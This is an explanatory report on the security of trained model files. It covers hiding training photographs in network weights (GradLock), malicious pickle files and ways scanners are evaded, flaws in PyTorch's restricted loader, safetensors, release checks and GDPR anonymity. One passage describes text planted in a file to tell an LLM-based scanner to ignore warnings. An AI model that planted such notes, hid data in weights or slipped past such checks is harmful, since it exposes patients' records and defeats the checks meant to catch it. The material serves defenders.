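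This remedy doesn't work against every method that Song and colleagues tried. In one exception, the malicious code adds artificial pictures to the training data and chooses their labels to encode private records. The code's author later sends the same pictures to the classifier and reads the records from its answers. Label-only access is enough for this. Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces from the training data of a classifier that answered only "male" or "female", using 170,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a day, that would take nearly six months.

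### GradLock

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* describes GradLock, an attack designed to survive the rounding and other compression that destroy data in low-order bits. Before training begins, malicious code multiplies the pixel values of private pictures by 0.01 and writes them into chosen weights near the network's output. During training, the code sets the gradients of those weights to zero so that they never change, and training adjusts the other weights to compensate. Someone who has the finished file and knows which weights hold the pictures can recover them by multiplying those weights by 100.

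The researchers hid 100 pictures in each of several networks and recovered almost perfect copies in under a second. The default setting left room for about 146 pictures and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The pictures remained recognisable after the weights were rounded to 8 bits, because the pixel values occupy the main part of each weight and not just its last digits. Removing 30% of the weights took away some of the colour, and 20 further rounds of training added visible noise, but neither hid the person's identity. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, with no measured recognition rate.

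GradLock uses 12,288 weights to store each picture of 64 by 64 pixels, so 146 pictures need about 1.8 million. The researchers made the network's final layers 1,024 units wide to provide enough room. An ordinary ResNet-18 that recognises 530 people has only about 271,000 weights in its last layer, enough for at most 22 pictures. Final layers much larger than the task requires are therefore a reason to look more closely at the training code.

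The researchers tested whether users would notice the attack by giving it to 30 final-year software students as part of a course project. They hid it in a function called `initialize()` and graded the students mainly on how well their classifiers worked. The paper's summary states that 93.3% of participants failed to detect it, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The main text gives 93.3% as the share who ran the code without examining it and 16.7% as the share who tried to inspect it, which add up to more than 100%. The appendix uses 93.3% for the share who submitted the compromised model. The clearest result is that one student in 30 identified the malicious code, with help from an AI code-review tool. The students had limited knowledge of deep learning and no particular reason to be suspicious, so the study is weak evidence of how a security reviewer would do.

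### Checking the training code

Checking the finished weights is an unreliable way to find hidden records. The GradLock paper compared ten normal and ten compromised networks for each of three datasets and found mostly small differences in the overall distribution of weights. On one dataset, however, the typical spread of the weights fell from 0.214 in the normal networks to 0.106 in the compromised ones. An owner could notice this difference only by knowing the normal spread for the same network, and few owners train a set of clean copies for comparison.

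Reordering the network's internal units might scramble the pictures. If the developer reorders the connections on both sides to match, the classifier gives the same answers, but the pixels are no longer where the attacker expects them. The researchers suggest this defence but did not test it. An attacker who knew about it might work out the new order, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values.

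It is safer to keep malicious code out of training in the first place. The developer can use code that someone competent has reviewed, and fix the exact version of everything it depends on. The review has to include the installed libraries. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues built a compromised library that hides training settings, though not records, in a network's weights. The malware scanners they tried didn't flag the library, and the hidden settings survive low-bit resetting, pruning and further training.

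Differential privacy can't replace this review. Its guarantee holds only if the training code actually clips the gradients and adds the noise, and code can copy photographs into the weights and still report any value of ε.

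## Model files that run code when loaded, and formats that cannot

Malicious training code can steal records only if a developer runs it, whereas a malicious pickle file runs its code when anyone loads it. That code can read whatever the person loading the file can read, including records unrelated to the model. Formats that hold only numbers remove this risk.

### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

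Pickle can save almost any Python object, including types that a programmer has defined, so a fixed layout of values would not be enough. A pickle file is a short program that rebuilds the object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple machine inside Python that runs this program. The program's instructions add and remove items at the top of a pile called a stack. When the program stops, the top item is the finished object.

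A PyTorch state dict, the named collection of a model's arrays, comes back in roughly these steps:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|
| Import the function `OrderedDict` | function |
| Add an empty list of arguments | function, arguments |
| Call the function | empty dictionary |
| Add the name "weight" | dictionary, "weight" |
| Import PyTorch's array-building function, add its arguments and call it | dictionary, "weight", array |
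| Store the array under the name | dictionary with one entry |
| Stop | Python returns the dictionary |

The import and call instructions are the dangerous ones. The import instruction reads a name from the file and fetches the function of that name from any Python library on the computer. The call instruction runs the function with arguments that the file supplies. The functions in the table build a dictionary and an array, but the format also lets a file call functions that delete files, open network connections or pass commands to the operating system.

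Programmers use this freedom legitimately when they give their own type of object a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file as instructions for rebuilding the object. An attacker doesn't need the method, since they can write the instructions directly.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows an altered model file in which the attacker's instructions come before the original model's. Such a file can steal data and still deliver a working classifier, so testing the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the attack. Inspecting the loaded object is also too late, because the code has already run. Kellas and colleagues point out that the file can instead replace one of the classifier's functions, so that the attacker's code runs the first time someone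 uses the classifier.

### What the code can reach

The code runs with the permissions of the person or program that loads the file. Suppose a hospital researcher downloads a general image classifier to retrain it on patients' scans. If the file is malicious, its code can copy every scan that the researcher can open, along with any passwords and access keys saved on the machine. The attacker gets the original scans, whereas inversion would produce a likeness at best. The patients' data is exposed even though the downloaded model was never trained on it.

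The code can also copy other model files on the machine. If one of them is a face recogniser that the hospital offers only through a prediction service, the attacker now has white-box access to it.

According to Kellas and colleagues, malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing trained models, have collected details of the victim's computer, stolen login credentials and opened reverse shells, which let an attacker run commands on the computer remotely. They cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

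Someone who has to open an untrusted pickle can limit the damage by using an isolated machine or container with no private data, saved passwords or network connection. The isolation has to last as long as the object is in use, because the attacker's code may not run until one of the object's functions is called.

### How common pickle still is

Security specialists have warned about pickle since at least 2011, but it remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Each repository is a folder containing one or more models and their accompanying files. Of the repositories examined, 44.9% contained a pickle model. Those with only pickle models together had more than 400 million downloads a month, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only in that format.

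Newer repositories use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This count leaves out older repositories, whose files are still available to download, so it doesn't show that pickle's share of all popular repositories fell from 45% to 9%. The 929 include repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safer format.

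### Scanners

A scanner inspects a model file and warns about functions that look dangerous. ModelScan, for example, compares the functions a file imports with a list of forbidden ones. Kellas and colleagues tried it on 84 files labelled malicious, and it missed nine. Five of those used functions that weren't on the list. Three others fetched further instructions while running, which a scanner can't detect by reading the file. The last contained several stop instructions, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. Python would have stopped there too, so that file was harmless unless another program loaded it in an unusual way.

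ModelTracer loads a file and monitors the resulting requests to the operating system. It missed 40 of the 84 because it looks for a few actions, such as opening a network connection, and doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Ignoring file access is a serious gap for anyone guarding confidential records. Qin and colleagues also consider ModelTracer unsafe to run on one's own computer, since it has to load the possibly malicious file to examine it.

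A longer list of forbidden functions catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models. For example, the function `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but the popular YOLO image-recognition models also need it when they load. Hugging Face's scanning had labelled 21 of the recent pickle files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found nothing malicious. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless files in one of their tests. Fickling, which accepts only a very short list of functions, flagged 99.6%. Users who see that many false warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

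A scanner can also fail because it reads the file differently from the program that will load it. Many model files are archives with a pickle inside, and PyTorch can unpack some archives that scanners can't. Qin and colleagues tested seven malicious files that exploit this difference, and none of the three scanners could examine any of them.

They also found a new way for malicious files to mislead scanners. Some pickle instructions refer to a function by number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table before the lookup, so a scanner that uses the original table will misidentify the function. ModelScan marked both of their test files as safe. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it didn't recognise the library that manages the table.

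### PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader lets a model file call only the functions on an approved list and stops if the file calls any other. PyTorch added one in version 1.13, in November 2022, as a setting called `weights_only`. Users had to turn it on until version 2.6, when it became the default for any program that doesn't supply its own pickle module. The developers described the change as an important security improvement.

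The list covers what a plain state dict needs, along with some simple types. According to a comment in the source code, reproduced in Debian's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, it includes the functions that rebuild arrays and a few classes such as `OrderedDict`. The loader can't import anything new while it reads the file.

The new default broke some existing programs. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned that files containing a whole model object would fail to load, though plain state dicts would load as before. Users would have to approve extra functions to load files with NumPy arrays.

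When the loader rejects a file, the error message suggests adding the missing function to the list or turning off the restriction. Turning it off will probably work but can let the file run any code. The documentation recommends either step only for files from a trusted source. Administrators who can't edit a program can force restricted loading everywhere with a PyTorch environment variable, which is set outside the program. A second variable turns off the restriction wherever the programmer didn't specify a choice, so the administrator should check that it isn't set.

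Kellas and colleagues sampled popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format to find out how often users face this decision. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the restricted loader blocked under its default list. Those 219 were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month.

The flair library, which finds names and other items in text, depends on such models. Its developers turned restricted loading off so that their models would open. Hugging Face's scanner warned about suspicious imports in one popular flair model. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read both the file's instructions and flair's source code, which few users would do for each model they download.

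### Flaws in the restricted loader

The restricted loader has also had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025) describes one that let a malicious file run commands even with `weights_only` turned on. OSV rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and was fixed in 2.6.0. The restriction was still optional in the affected versions, so the flaw removed the protection from users who had chosen to turn it on. The researcher who reported the flaw says in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's security page had treated loading with `weights_only` as safe.

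A second flaw became public on January 27, 2026, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* describes how a file could apply the instruction for storing dictionary entries to objects that were not dictionaries, or declare an array size that didn't match the data in the archive. Either could corrupt the computer's memory without calling a forbidden function, and might then let the attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

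PyTorch's developers now state these limits. They try to prevent memory corruption in restricted loading but don't promise to, and they offer no protection against files designed to crash the program or exhaust its resources. Users should therefore leave the restriction on and keep PyTorch up to date. Version 2.15 was released on October 28, 2026, well after both fixes.

### A separate list for each library

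PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, tries to keep the security of a restricted loader while accepting more harmless models. It works out a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code before anyone opens a model file:

1. Start with the class, or type, of model that the library is supposed to load.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, permit the function that the method returns, and add the types of that function's arguments to a queue.
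3. Otherwise, permit the class itself, and add its variants and the types of its component parts to the queue.
4. Take the next type from the queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

This produces a list of things the file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. The analysis took 9 to 30 seconds per library and only has to be repeated when the library changes.

Python lets programs attach new parts to an object at any time, so reading the source code can miss functions that a harmless model needs. When a model imports something that isn't on PickleBall's list, PickleBall therefore puts an empty substitute in its place and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Many flair models, for example, contain leftover training details that aren't needed for prediction, and these models load and work normally with the substitutes.

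Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on the 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries.

| Tool | Malicious files caught | Harmless models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 236 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | 44 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 |

PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Both blocked every malicious file, so PickleBall was more convenient but no more secure in this test. The per-library figures imply that PickleBall opened 46 of the 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader refused, and failed on two that PyTorch's loader accepted. PickleBall rejected 36 of the 51 models from the newer of two YOLO libraries, mostly because the files and the library used different names for the same function.

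Qin and colleagues later examined the 84 malicious files and found that one, a model for judging the sentiment of tweets, was harmless. Blocking all 83 real attacks is still a strong result, but they were written for users without this protection. An attacker who knew the list could try to combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, though nobody had reported such an attack when they wrote. The lists can permit more functions than some models use. The models from one speech library each call two functions, while PickleBall's list for that library permits 61.

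PickleBall also takes more manual work than the short procedure suggests. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis software could read it, and they used PyTorch's own list for parts the software couldn't analyse.

### DITTO and the purpose of a function

DITTO, a scanner from Qin and colleagues, checks how a file uses a function, not only the function's name. It uses PyTorch or another trusted library to locate the pickle inside the model file, so it examines the same instructions that a normal load would run. It then steps through them in a simulated machine, carrying out the routine instructions but only recording the risky ones (imports, calls and changes to existing objects). It also tracks changes to the numbered table that earlier scanners misread.

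A language model reads the record and decides whether the file is rebuilding a classifier or doing something else. In the record for a YOLO model, `getattr` fetches a standard part of the network, which is harmless. The same procedure should identify an attack if a file passes a string of code to a function that executes it.

The records can be enormous, so DITTO first removes every step unrelated to a risky one. This cut the text the language model had to read by 89% on average. It also improved the verdicts, with 7 false alarms compared with 50 when the model read the full record.

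Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. It caught all 92 and wrongly flagged about seven harmless files per run, or 0.7%, compared with 28.7% for PickleScan. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it managed to scan, but this excludes seven archives it couldn't read. If these false alarm rates held for the 9,544 pickle files in the recent repositories, and nearly all were harmless, DITTO would raise about 67 false alarms and PickleScan about 2,700. DITTO takes four seconds per file and the other scanners take a fraction of a second, but the difference hardly matters when checking a single download.

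But the result depends heavily on the language model. The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although Qin and colleagues describe the missed files as demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. Even with DeepSeek, 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs came from final verdicts that contradicted the language model's reasoning.

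An attacker can also put text in the file to influence the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once, with a note telling it to ignore warnings about a supposedly standard operation, and DITTO still caught the attack. One attempt is little evidence that DITTO would catch an attacker who can keep rewording the note until it works. If DITTO wrongly passes a file and the user opens it with ordinary pickle, nothing else stops the malicious code from running. It therefore makes more sense to use DITTO when deciding whether to approve a model that a restricted loader has refused.

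### Inside a safetensors file

All these tools try to control a format that can express almost any instruction. Hugging Face's safetensors format, introduced in 2022, instead has no instructions for the loader to execute. Casey and colleagues describe a safetensors file as having three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header, in the text format JSON, lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the arrays' numbers.

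Take the last layer of a classifier that turns 512 features into scores for ten classes. It has 10 × 512 = 5,120 weights and ten biases, the constants that the layer adds to the scores. At four bytes per number, the weights need 20,480 bytes and the biases need 40. The header could read:

`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[10,512],"data_offsets":[0,20480]},"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[10],"data_offsets":[20480,20520]}}`

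F32 means a four-byte number. Positions are relative to the start of the numbers, and each range includes its first position but not its second. Three spaces at the end pad the header from 133 characters to 136, a multiple of eight, so that the numbers start at a convenient place in the file.

| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–8 | The number 136 |
| 8–144 | The header |
| 144–20,624 | 5,120 weights |
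| 20,624–20,664 | 10 biases |

To load the file, a program reads the length, then the header, and checks that each range fits its array, for example that 10 × 512 × 4 is 20,480. It then copies the numbers into memory or uses them directly from the disk. It never fetches a function by a name that the file supplies. An attacker can change the numbers and the names, but if the attacker enters a command as an array's name, the program treats it as a name and does not run it.

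Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that the safetensors format limits the header to 100 MB, which prevents a file from making a program read an endless header. The header gives each array's position, so a program can read one array without loading the others.

An attacker could still exploit a mistake in the loading software, as with the memory flaw in PyTorch's loader. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI therefore paid the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the firm found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The firm did find imprecise wording in the format's specification and missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats. A scanner might read such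 a file as harmless arrays while another program reads it as something else. The developers fixed both problems.

The three organisations that ordered the audit also wanted safetensors to succeed, but they published the full report, and EleutherAI acknowledges that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. The library is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Its loader only copies numbers, which leaves far less room for error than having to restrict what a program can do.

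### Support in PyTorch

On April 8, 2026, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced that safetensors had joined it as a hosted project. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, which now holds the trademark and the code repository. Hugging Face's two main developers still lead the work, and existing files load as before. Hugging Face said it was working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch might use safetensors to save models.

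PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support to the tools that save very large models across many machines. Version 2.13, released in July 2026, lets the ordinary loading function, `torch.load`, recognise and open safetensors files without a separate library (PyTorch, 2026). The developers label both features "API unstable", meaning the way programs use them may change.

PyTorch can read safetensors files, but its May 2026 documentation still describes `torch.save` as using pickle by default, so a developer who wants a safetensors file should specify that format explicitly. Because `torch.load` opens both formats, a program that should accept only arrays is better off calling the safetensors library directly.

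### Other formats

A safetensors file leaves out the network's design, so the recipient needs separate code that defines how the arrays fit together. Several other formats include the design, and they differ in what a file can make the recipient's computer do.

| Format | What it stores | What a file can make the software run |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object | Any function on the machine |
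| safetensors | Arrays and descriptive text | Nothing |
| GGUF | Arrays, settings and descriptive text | No known dangerous operations in the format |
| ONNX | Arrays and a network design | Operations from a defined set |
| Keras files | Arrays and a network design | Python functions inside special layers, if the loader allows them |
| skops | scikit-learn objects | Functions and types on a trusted list |

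GGUF is a common file format for large language models, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in it. Its metadata can include a template for formatting conversations, which classifiers don't need. Chat programs run this template, so they need to restrict what it can do.

The sources disagree about ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. Casey and colleagues list it among the formats in which an attacker can inject code that runs on loading. Kellas and colleagues say only that it permits operations someone could abuse in particular settings, and they know of no real attacks. The narrower description fits the format better. An ONNX file describes a network as a series of mathematical operations that the software already implements, and it has no instruction for importing an arbitrary Python function. If a model needs extra operations, the user must install them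 separately, and that software deserves the same caution as any other program.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers put their own Python function in a Lambda layer. A saved model can include this function, but in the newer Keras format it loads only if the user turns off a safety setting. Kellas and colleagues list the older H5 format, which many Keras models still use, among those that can run code when loaded.

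For scikit-learn models, skops stores a description of the object and rebuilds only types that are on its trusted list or that the user has approved. Like PyTorch's restricted loader, it is therefore only as safe as the types on that list and those that users add. It also saves the whole object, including any training rows that the model keeps.

### What conversion leaves behind

Converting a classifier to safetensors leaves it as open to inversion as before, and the file's header helps an attacker find the weights. In the ten-class layer, each class has 512 four-byte weights, or 2,048 bytes, so the weights for the fourth class occupy bytes 6,144 to 8,192 of the data. A safetensors file can also carry photographs that malicious training code hid in the weights, and only a signature could show who made the file.

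Converting a pickle file is itself risky, because someone has to open it to extract its arrays. If the file is malicious, its code runs on that person's computer unless they use a restricted loader or do the conversion on an isolated machine. People who open only the converted file avoid this risk.

Many repositories keep the pickle file alongside a safetensors version. Hugging Face has an online tool that converts PyTorch models to safetensors and sends the owner a request to add the result as a new file. Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignored these requests. Accepting one leaves the old file in place unless the owner deletes it, and Kellas and colleagues found that owners often keep it to support older software. In their survey, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. The safety of a repository's users depends on which file their software opens. Deleting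 the pickle from the current version may not protect them, because these repositories keep their history and a program can request an earlier version.

Keeping the original pickle after converting a model to safetensors can also be a privacy problem for the people in the training data. If the pickle contains an optimiser's state or the words a vectoriser discarded, anyone who can open the old file still has access to that information.

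Other files in the repository may run code too. A classifier for hospital records usually needs a preprocessing step that fills gaps and rescales numbers, and developers often save that step as a separate pickle. Kellas and colleagues also found retrained versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle holding the training settings. PickleBall opened the main files of two models from MeloTTS, a text-to-speech library, but blocked another pickle that the library tried to load when the researchers used the models. Some repositories include Python files that define an unusual network, and the recipient has to run these files before using the arrays. The recipient should therefore check every file that the software will load before opening a model. The owner can make this easier by publishing preprocessing settings as plain text and removing unneeded pickles.

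## Deciding who gets the file: release checks, encryption and signatures

A safe file format doesn't prevent inversion, so the owner still has to decide who gets the file. They can release it, keep it on a server and offer only predictions, or let nobody outside use the model. Trusted research environments, the secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential records, make this decision whenever a researcher asks to take a trained model out.

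### Release it, host it or keep it inside

In *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, describes two ways to give people access to a model. Under "model disclosure controls", staff test the model and release the file only if it passes. Under "model query controls", the file may still contain personal data, but it stays on a secure server that limits who can send queries and how many. This may reduce the need to test the model, but DARE UK suggests using both kinds of control for highly sensitive data.

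A hospital might prefer to have the model built into a medical device. Software on the device can also limit queries, but these limits are easier to bypass than a web service's. The device has to contain the weights, so anyone who extracts them has white-box access.

Keeping every model inside a trusted research environment avoids these risks, but other researchers then can't reproduce results that depend on those models, as Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*.

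*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* reports interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign trusted research environments, none of which had a mature process for checking models before release. DARE UK's literature search the following year found no example of a data breach from a trained model. That is only mildly reassuring, because owners can't see attacks on downloaded files.

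### Why a model is harder to check than a table

Staff at these facilities traditionally classify results as safe or unsafe. A table of counts is unsafe because it might show, for instance, that the only female accountant in Cornwall died of a new Covid variant. The coefficients of an ordinary regression are safe because each one depends on every record and none of them describes a single person.

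*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) explains why a neural network can't be assumed safe to release just because it looks like a regression with far more coefficients. Some models store training records, and researchers may not realise that this makes the file unreleasable. Models also give a dishonest researcher a better reason to smuggle data out. Someone who can already see the records gains little by hiding a few numbers in a table, but a model file has room for a complete scan or genome, which may be valuable outside.

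Staff also lack an agreed definition of disclosure. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of a scan of an unusual tumour that the patient's doctors might recognise even in an imperfect reconstruction. Computer scientists tend to measure how often an attacker is right, but data providers also worry about people who only think they have identified a patient, because that can damage public trust just as much.

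One practical point favours the staff. A statistician may produce dozens of regressions in a project, but a researcher usually asks to release only one finished model, so staff can afford a detailed review. DARE UK recommends several checks, each of which leaves gaps:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The file is much smaller than the training data | A complete copy of the data | A partial copy, such as the 441 patient records in the SVM described earlier |
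| Staff read the training code | Obvious attempts to hide data | Malicious code in an installed library |
| The file type is on an approved list | Formats that staff have not approved | Anything in the weights |
| The model performs as expected on data the researcher never saw | A file that isn't the model the researcher described | Hidden records that don't affect predictions |
| Staff run simulated attacks | Leaks that those attacks can find | Leaks that need a different attack |

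Some harmless models would also fail the size check. A large network trained on a small table, for example, would fail even if it had memorised nothing.

If the researcher uses differential privacy, DARE UK wants staff to choose the random seed, the starting number from which the computer generates the noise. Someone who knows the seed may be able to regenerate the noise and subtract it. A researcher who chooses the seed could also try many and submit the model that reveals the most.

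### Checks before training

SACRO-ML, the free Python package that Smith, Preen and colleagues built for these facilities, automates part of this work. It provides modified versions of common models, including decision trees, random forests, SVMs and Keras networks, which researchers use in the same way as the originals. Staff write their limits in a file that researchers can't edit. The package checks the researcher's settings against those limits and warns if a setting is risky.

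By default, scikit-learn's trees can have leaves that contain a single person. If staff have set a minimum leaf size of 10, the package warns the researcher before they spend hours training a forest that staff would probably reject. For SVMs and Keras networks, the package uses differentially private training where it can, and the limit applies to ε. This limit has to be a maximum to protect patients, because a smaller ε gives stronger privacy, although Smith, Preen and colleagues describe it as a minimum.

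SACRO-ML also detects settings that someone has changed without retraining the model. A trained scikit-learn model stores its settings alongside what it has learned. A researcher could train a tree with a minimum leaf size of 1, change the stored setting to 10 and ask for its release. The tree would still have leaves containing one person, but a checker who read only the settings would see an acceptable value. This can happen by mistake, for instance if a researcher corrects the setting after a warning and forgets to retrain.

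When the researcher asks to release a model, the package writes a report for the staff, who make the decision. Acceptable settings alone can't justify approval, because some tree models that passed Preen and Smith's structural checks still leaked information.

### Simulated attacks after training

SACRO-ML therefore attacks the finished model as well. One of its attacks, LiRA, tests whether a given record was in the training data. The tester trains many similar models, some with the record and some without, and notes each model's confidence in the record's correct class. This gives two bell curves, one for each group, and the tester checks which curve better fits the confidence of the model under review.

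Suppose the confidence, on a suitable scale, averages 4 in models trained with the record and 1 in models trained without it, with a typical spread of 1 in both groups. The model under review scores 3.5. Its distance from the two averages is 0.5 and 2.5, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is

e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

The score is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data.

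A second membership attack gives the attacker the model's outputs for the researcher's actual training and test records, labelled by group. The attacker then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is an unrealistic advantage, since no outsider would have those labels. Smith, Preen and colleagues include the attack because staff can't control which new methods people will use on a model after its release, so staff need an estimate of the worst case. The estimate covers only what the outputs reveal, but an attacker with the file could also study the weights.

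Like the warfarin attack, the third attack infers a missing attribute by trying every possible value. If a single value gives the highest confidence, and that confidence is above a threshold, the attack returns that value. Otherwise it returns "don't know". For a numerical field such as age, it searches for one unbroken range of values, which must lie within 10% of the true value to count as correct.

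None of these attacks reconstructs a picture. A face recogniser could resist all of them and still allow someone with an image generator to produce a recognisable likeness, so staff reviewing a face recogniser would also need to run a generative inversion attack.

### The attribute risk ratio

A record is vulnerable if the attribute attack guesses its missing value correctly. For each attribute a, SACRO-ML compares the share of vulnerable records in the training and test sets:

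ARR(a) = share of training records that are vulnerable / share of test records that are vulnerable

If the attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 training records and 200 of 1,000 test records, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Smith, Preen and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign of leakage. At a ratio of 1, the attack works equally well on people who weren't in the training data, so it must be using general patterns.

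A ratio slightly above 1 can also be due to chance. With only 100 records in each set, rates of 30% and 20% give the same ratio of 1.5, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model leaked nothing. With 1,000 records in each set, a gap that large would almost never appear by chance.

Staff need to see the two percentages as well as the ratio. Rates of 3% and 2% also give 1.5, although far fewer people are exposed. If the attack works on 60% of each set, the ratio is 1, yet anyone with the model could guess a sensitive fact about most patients. The ratio is also an average, so it can look harmless while a handful of patients with a rare condition are badly exposed. Smith, Preen and colleagues criticise other privacy measures for this reason.

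### RELEASE-AI

These tests come late in a project, when changing the model takes a lot of work. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, July 2026) spreads the work over six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Its framework, RELEASE-AI, has 28 statements. Each states who is responsible, such as the researcher or the facility's operator, and has a priority of "must", "should" or "could".

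It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. A model that predicts demand for hospital beds and stays on an internal server would presumably need less scrutiny than a downloadable model trained on psychiatric notes. The tiers should help a facility spend its limited expertise on the riskiest projects, but someone has to judge how likely an attack is, with little historical evidence.

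An earlier poster on the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by the type of output they produce, so staff don't have to analyse every new algorithm from scratch. For models that store training records, it gives two options. The researcher can anonymise the training data and remove stored records where possible, or the facility can offer the model only through a controlled query service. For other groups, staff have to estimate the risk with simulated attacks.

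Some facilities have started to use such procedures. Cambridge University Hospitals led DARE UK's *VISTA accelerating the safe use of AI in health data research*, which started in early 2025 in the East of England's secure data environment. According to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*, the project received £393,725 and produced an AI risk assessment toolkit and separate procedures for researchers and for the staff who check their models.

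### When the law treats a model as personal data

The result of these tests can also affect which laws apply. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data but not anonymous data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, how to classify trained models. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to judge each case.

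A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set directly from the model. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough. Regulators have to consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the time and money needed and the chance that the model reaches people who weren't meant to have it.

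The forty-face recogniser would have trouble meeting the first condition, since anyone with its weights can reconstruct a face in seconds. An imperfect likeness can still count as personal data, because the EDPB includes inaccurate data inferred statistically from a model. The opinion also doesn't treat models as anonymous if they are designed to provide personal data about people in the training set. Its examples include a model that imitates one person's voice. A recogniser that names the people whose faces it learned from may belong in the same group, though the examples don't mention face recognition.

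Owners have a strong incentive to claim that a model is anonymous. In the EDPB's view, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not affect later use. Regulators should therefore ask owners for documentation, which can include evidence that the model resists current attacks.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on July 7, 2026, covers data in general. The final version will replace the 2014 guidance that the opinion on models refers to (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The public consultation ends on October 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

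Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Data passes the basic test if nobody can isolate one person's record, link records about the same person or infer facts about someone from it. If any of these is possible, the holder has to examine further whether anyone could realistically identify a person.

Under this approach, the security of a model file is part of the legal question. A hospital might argue that a partner has no realistic way to identify patients from a model, but that argument is weaker if the partner is likely to pass the file to someone who could. The EDPB also tells data holders to consider rogue employees and criminals where relevant. A contract that forbids identification can support technical measures but doesn't count as a legal prohibition. DARE UK's recommended licence terms against hacking a model would therefore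 carry limited weight under the draft, although the EDPB has no authority over British facilities.

The draft also recommends repeating the assessment as attacks improve. An owner can reassess a hosted model and withdraw it if necessary, but can't recall a file that strangers have downloaded.

### Who can read the stored file

An owner who decides not to publish the file still has to protect the stored copy. The first step is to give each person and program only the access they need. A prediction service needs to read the file when it starts but never needs to change it. A training program needs to write a new file but may not need to read older ones. Most researchers who use the service need neither read nor write access to the file.

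Programs prove their permissions with credentials, such as passwords or access tokens. A thief has little time to use a token that expires after an hour, but a permanent one may keep working for years after someone accidentally publishes it.

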